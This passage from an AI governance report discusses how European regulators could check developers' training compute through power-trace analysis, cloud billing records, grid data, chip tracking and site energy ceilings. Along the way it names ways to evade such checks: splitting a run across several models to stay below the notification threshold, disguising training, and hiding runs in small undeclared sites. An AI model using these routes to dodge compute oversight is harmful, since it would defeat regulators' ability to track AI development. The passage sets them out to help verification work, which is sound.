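An energy total cannot distinguish training from inference, but the variation of power over time can help. In simulations of whole data centers, a method by Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from the regular rhythm of training steps, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of inference workloads. The method detects a regular cycle, so other loads with a similar cycle can trigger it. It has not yet been shown to work on power readings from a real facility.

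Even if all the work was training, the total does not show how many models a site trained. Suppose it performed 3.6 × 10^25 model FLOP. If all of this went into one model, the developer has to notify the Commission. The same electricity could instead have trained four models with 9 × 10^24 model FLOP each, none of which reaches the notification threshold.

A regulator has to answer this from other records. Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies, which already collect data on their customers' hardware and activity for billing. Records showing that a customer used tens of thousands of closely connected accelerators for a certain length of time would be evidence of a large training run. But Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, where the Commission would need help from other governments or the companies' voluntary cooperation.

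### Sites that nobody has declared

A government could look for unknown sites in electricity grid data, but the sites that matter may not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At 38 percent utilization in BF16, those chips could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the European threshold. The same paper cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most data-center electricity is not used for AI.

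Harack and colleagues likewise expect observers outside a country to see only the broad outlines of its investment in computing and power. Such observers may notice a new 500-megawatt campus, but not a few racks in an existing building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards and monitoring data center construction. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make AI chips, so there are far fewer plants to watch than buildings with a large electricity supply. For the European Union, Erben and colleagues propose a map of large computing clusters based on public announcements and reports from companies and chip sellers. They regard satellite images, energy tracking and other intelligence methods as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

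Energy ceilings can still help reveal an unknown site if the verifier has separate proof of how much training took place. For example, if repeating parts of a training run shows that a model took 10^27 FLOP, and the ceilings of all the developer's known sites add up to 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, then at least 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP must have been performed somewhere the verifier does not know about.
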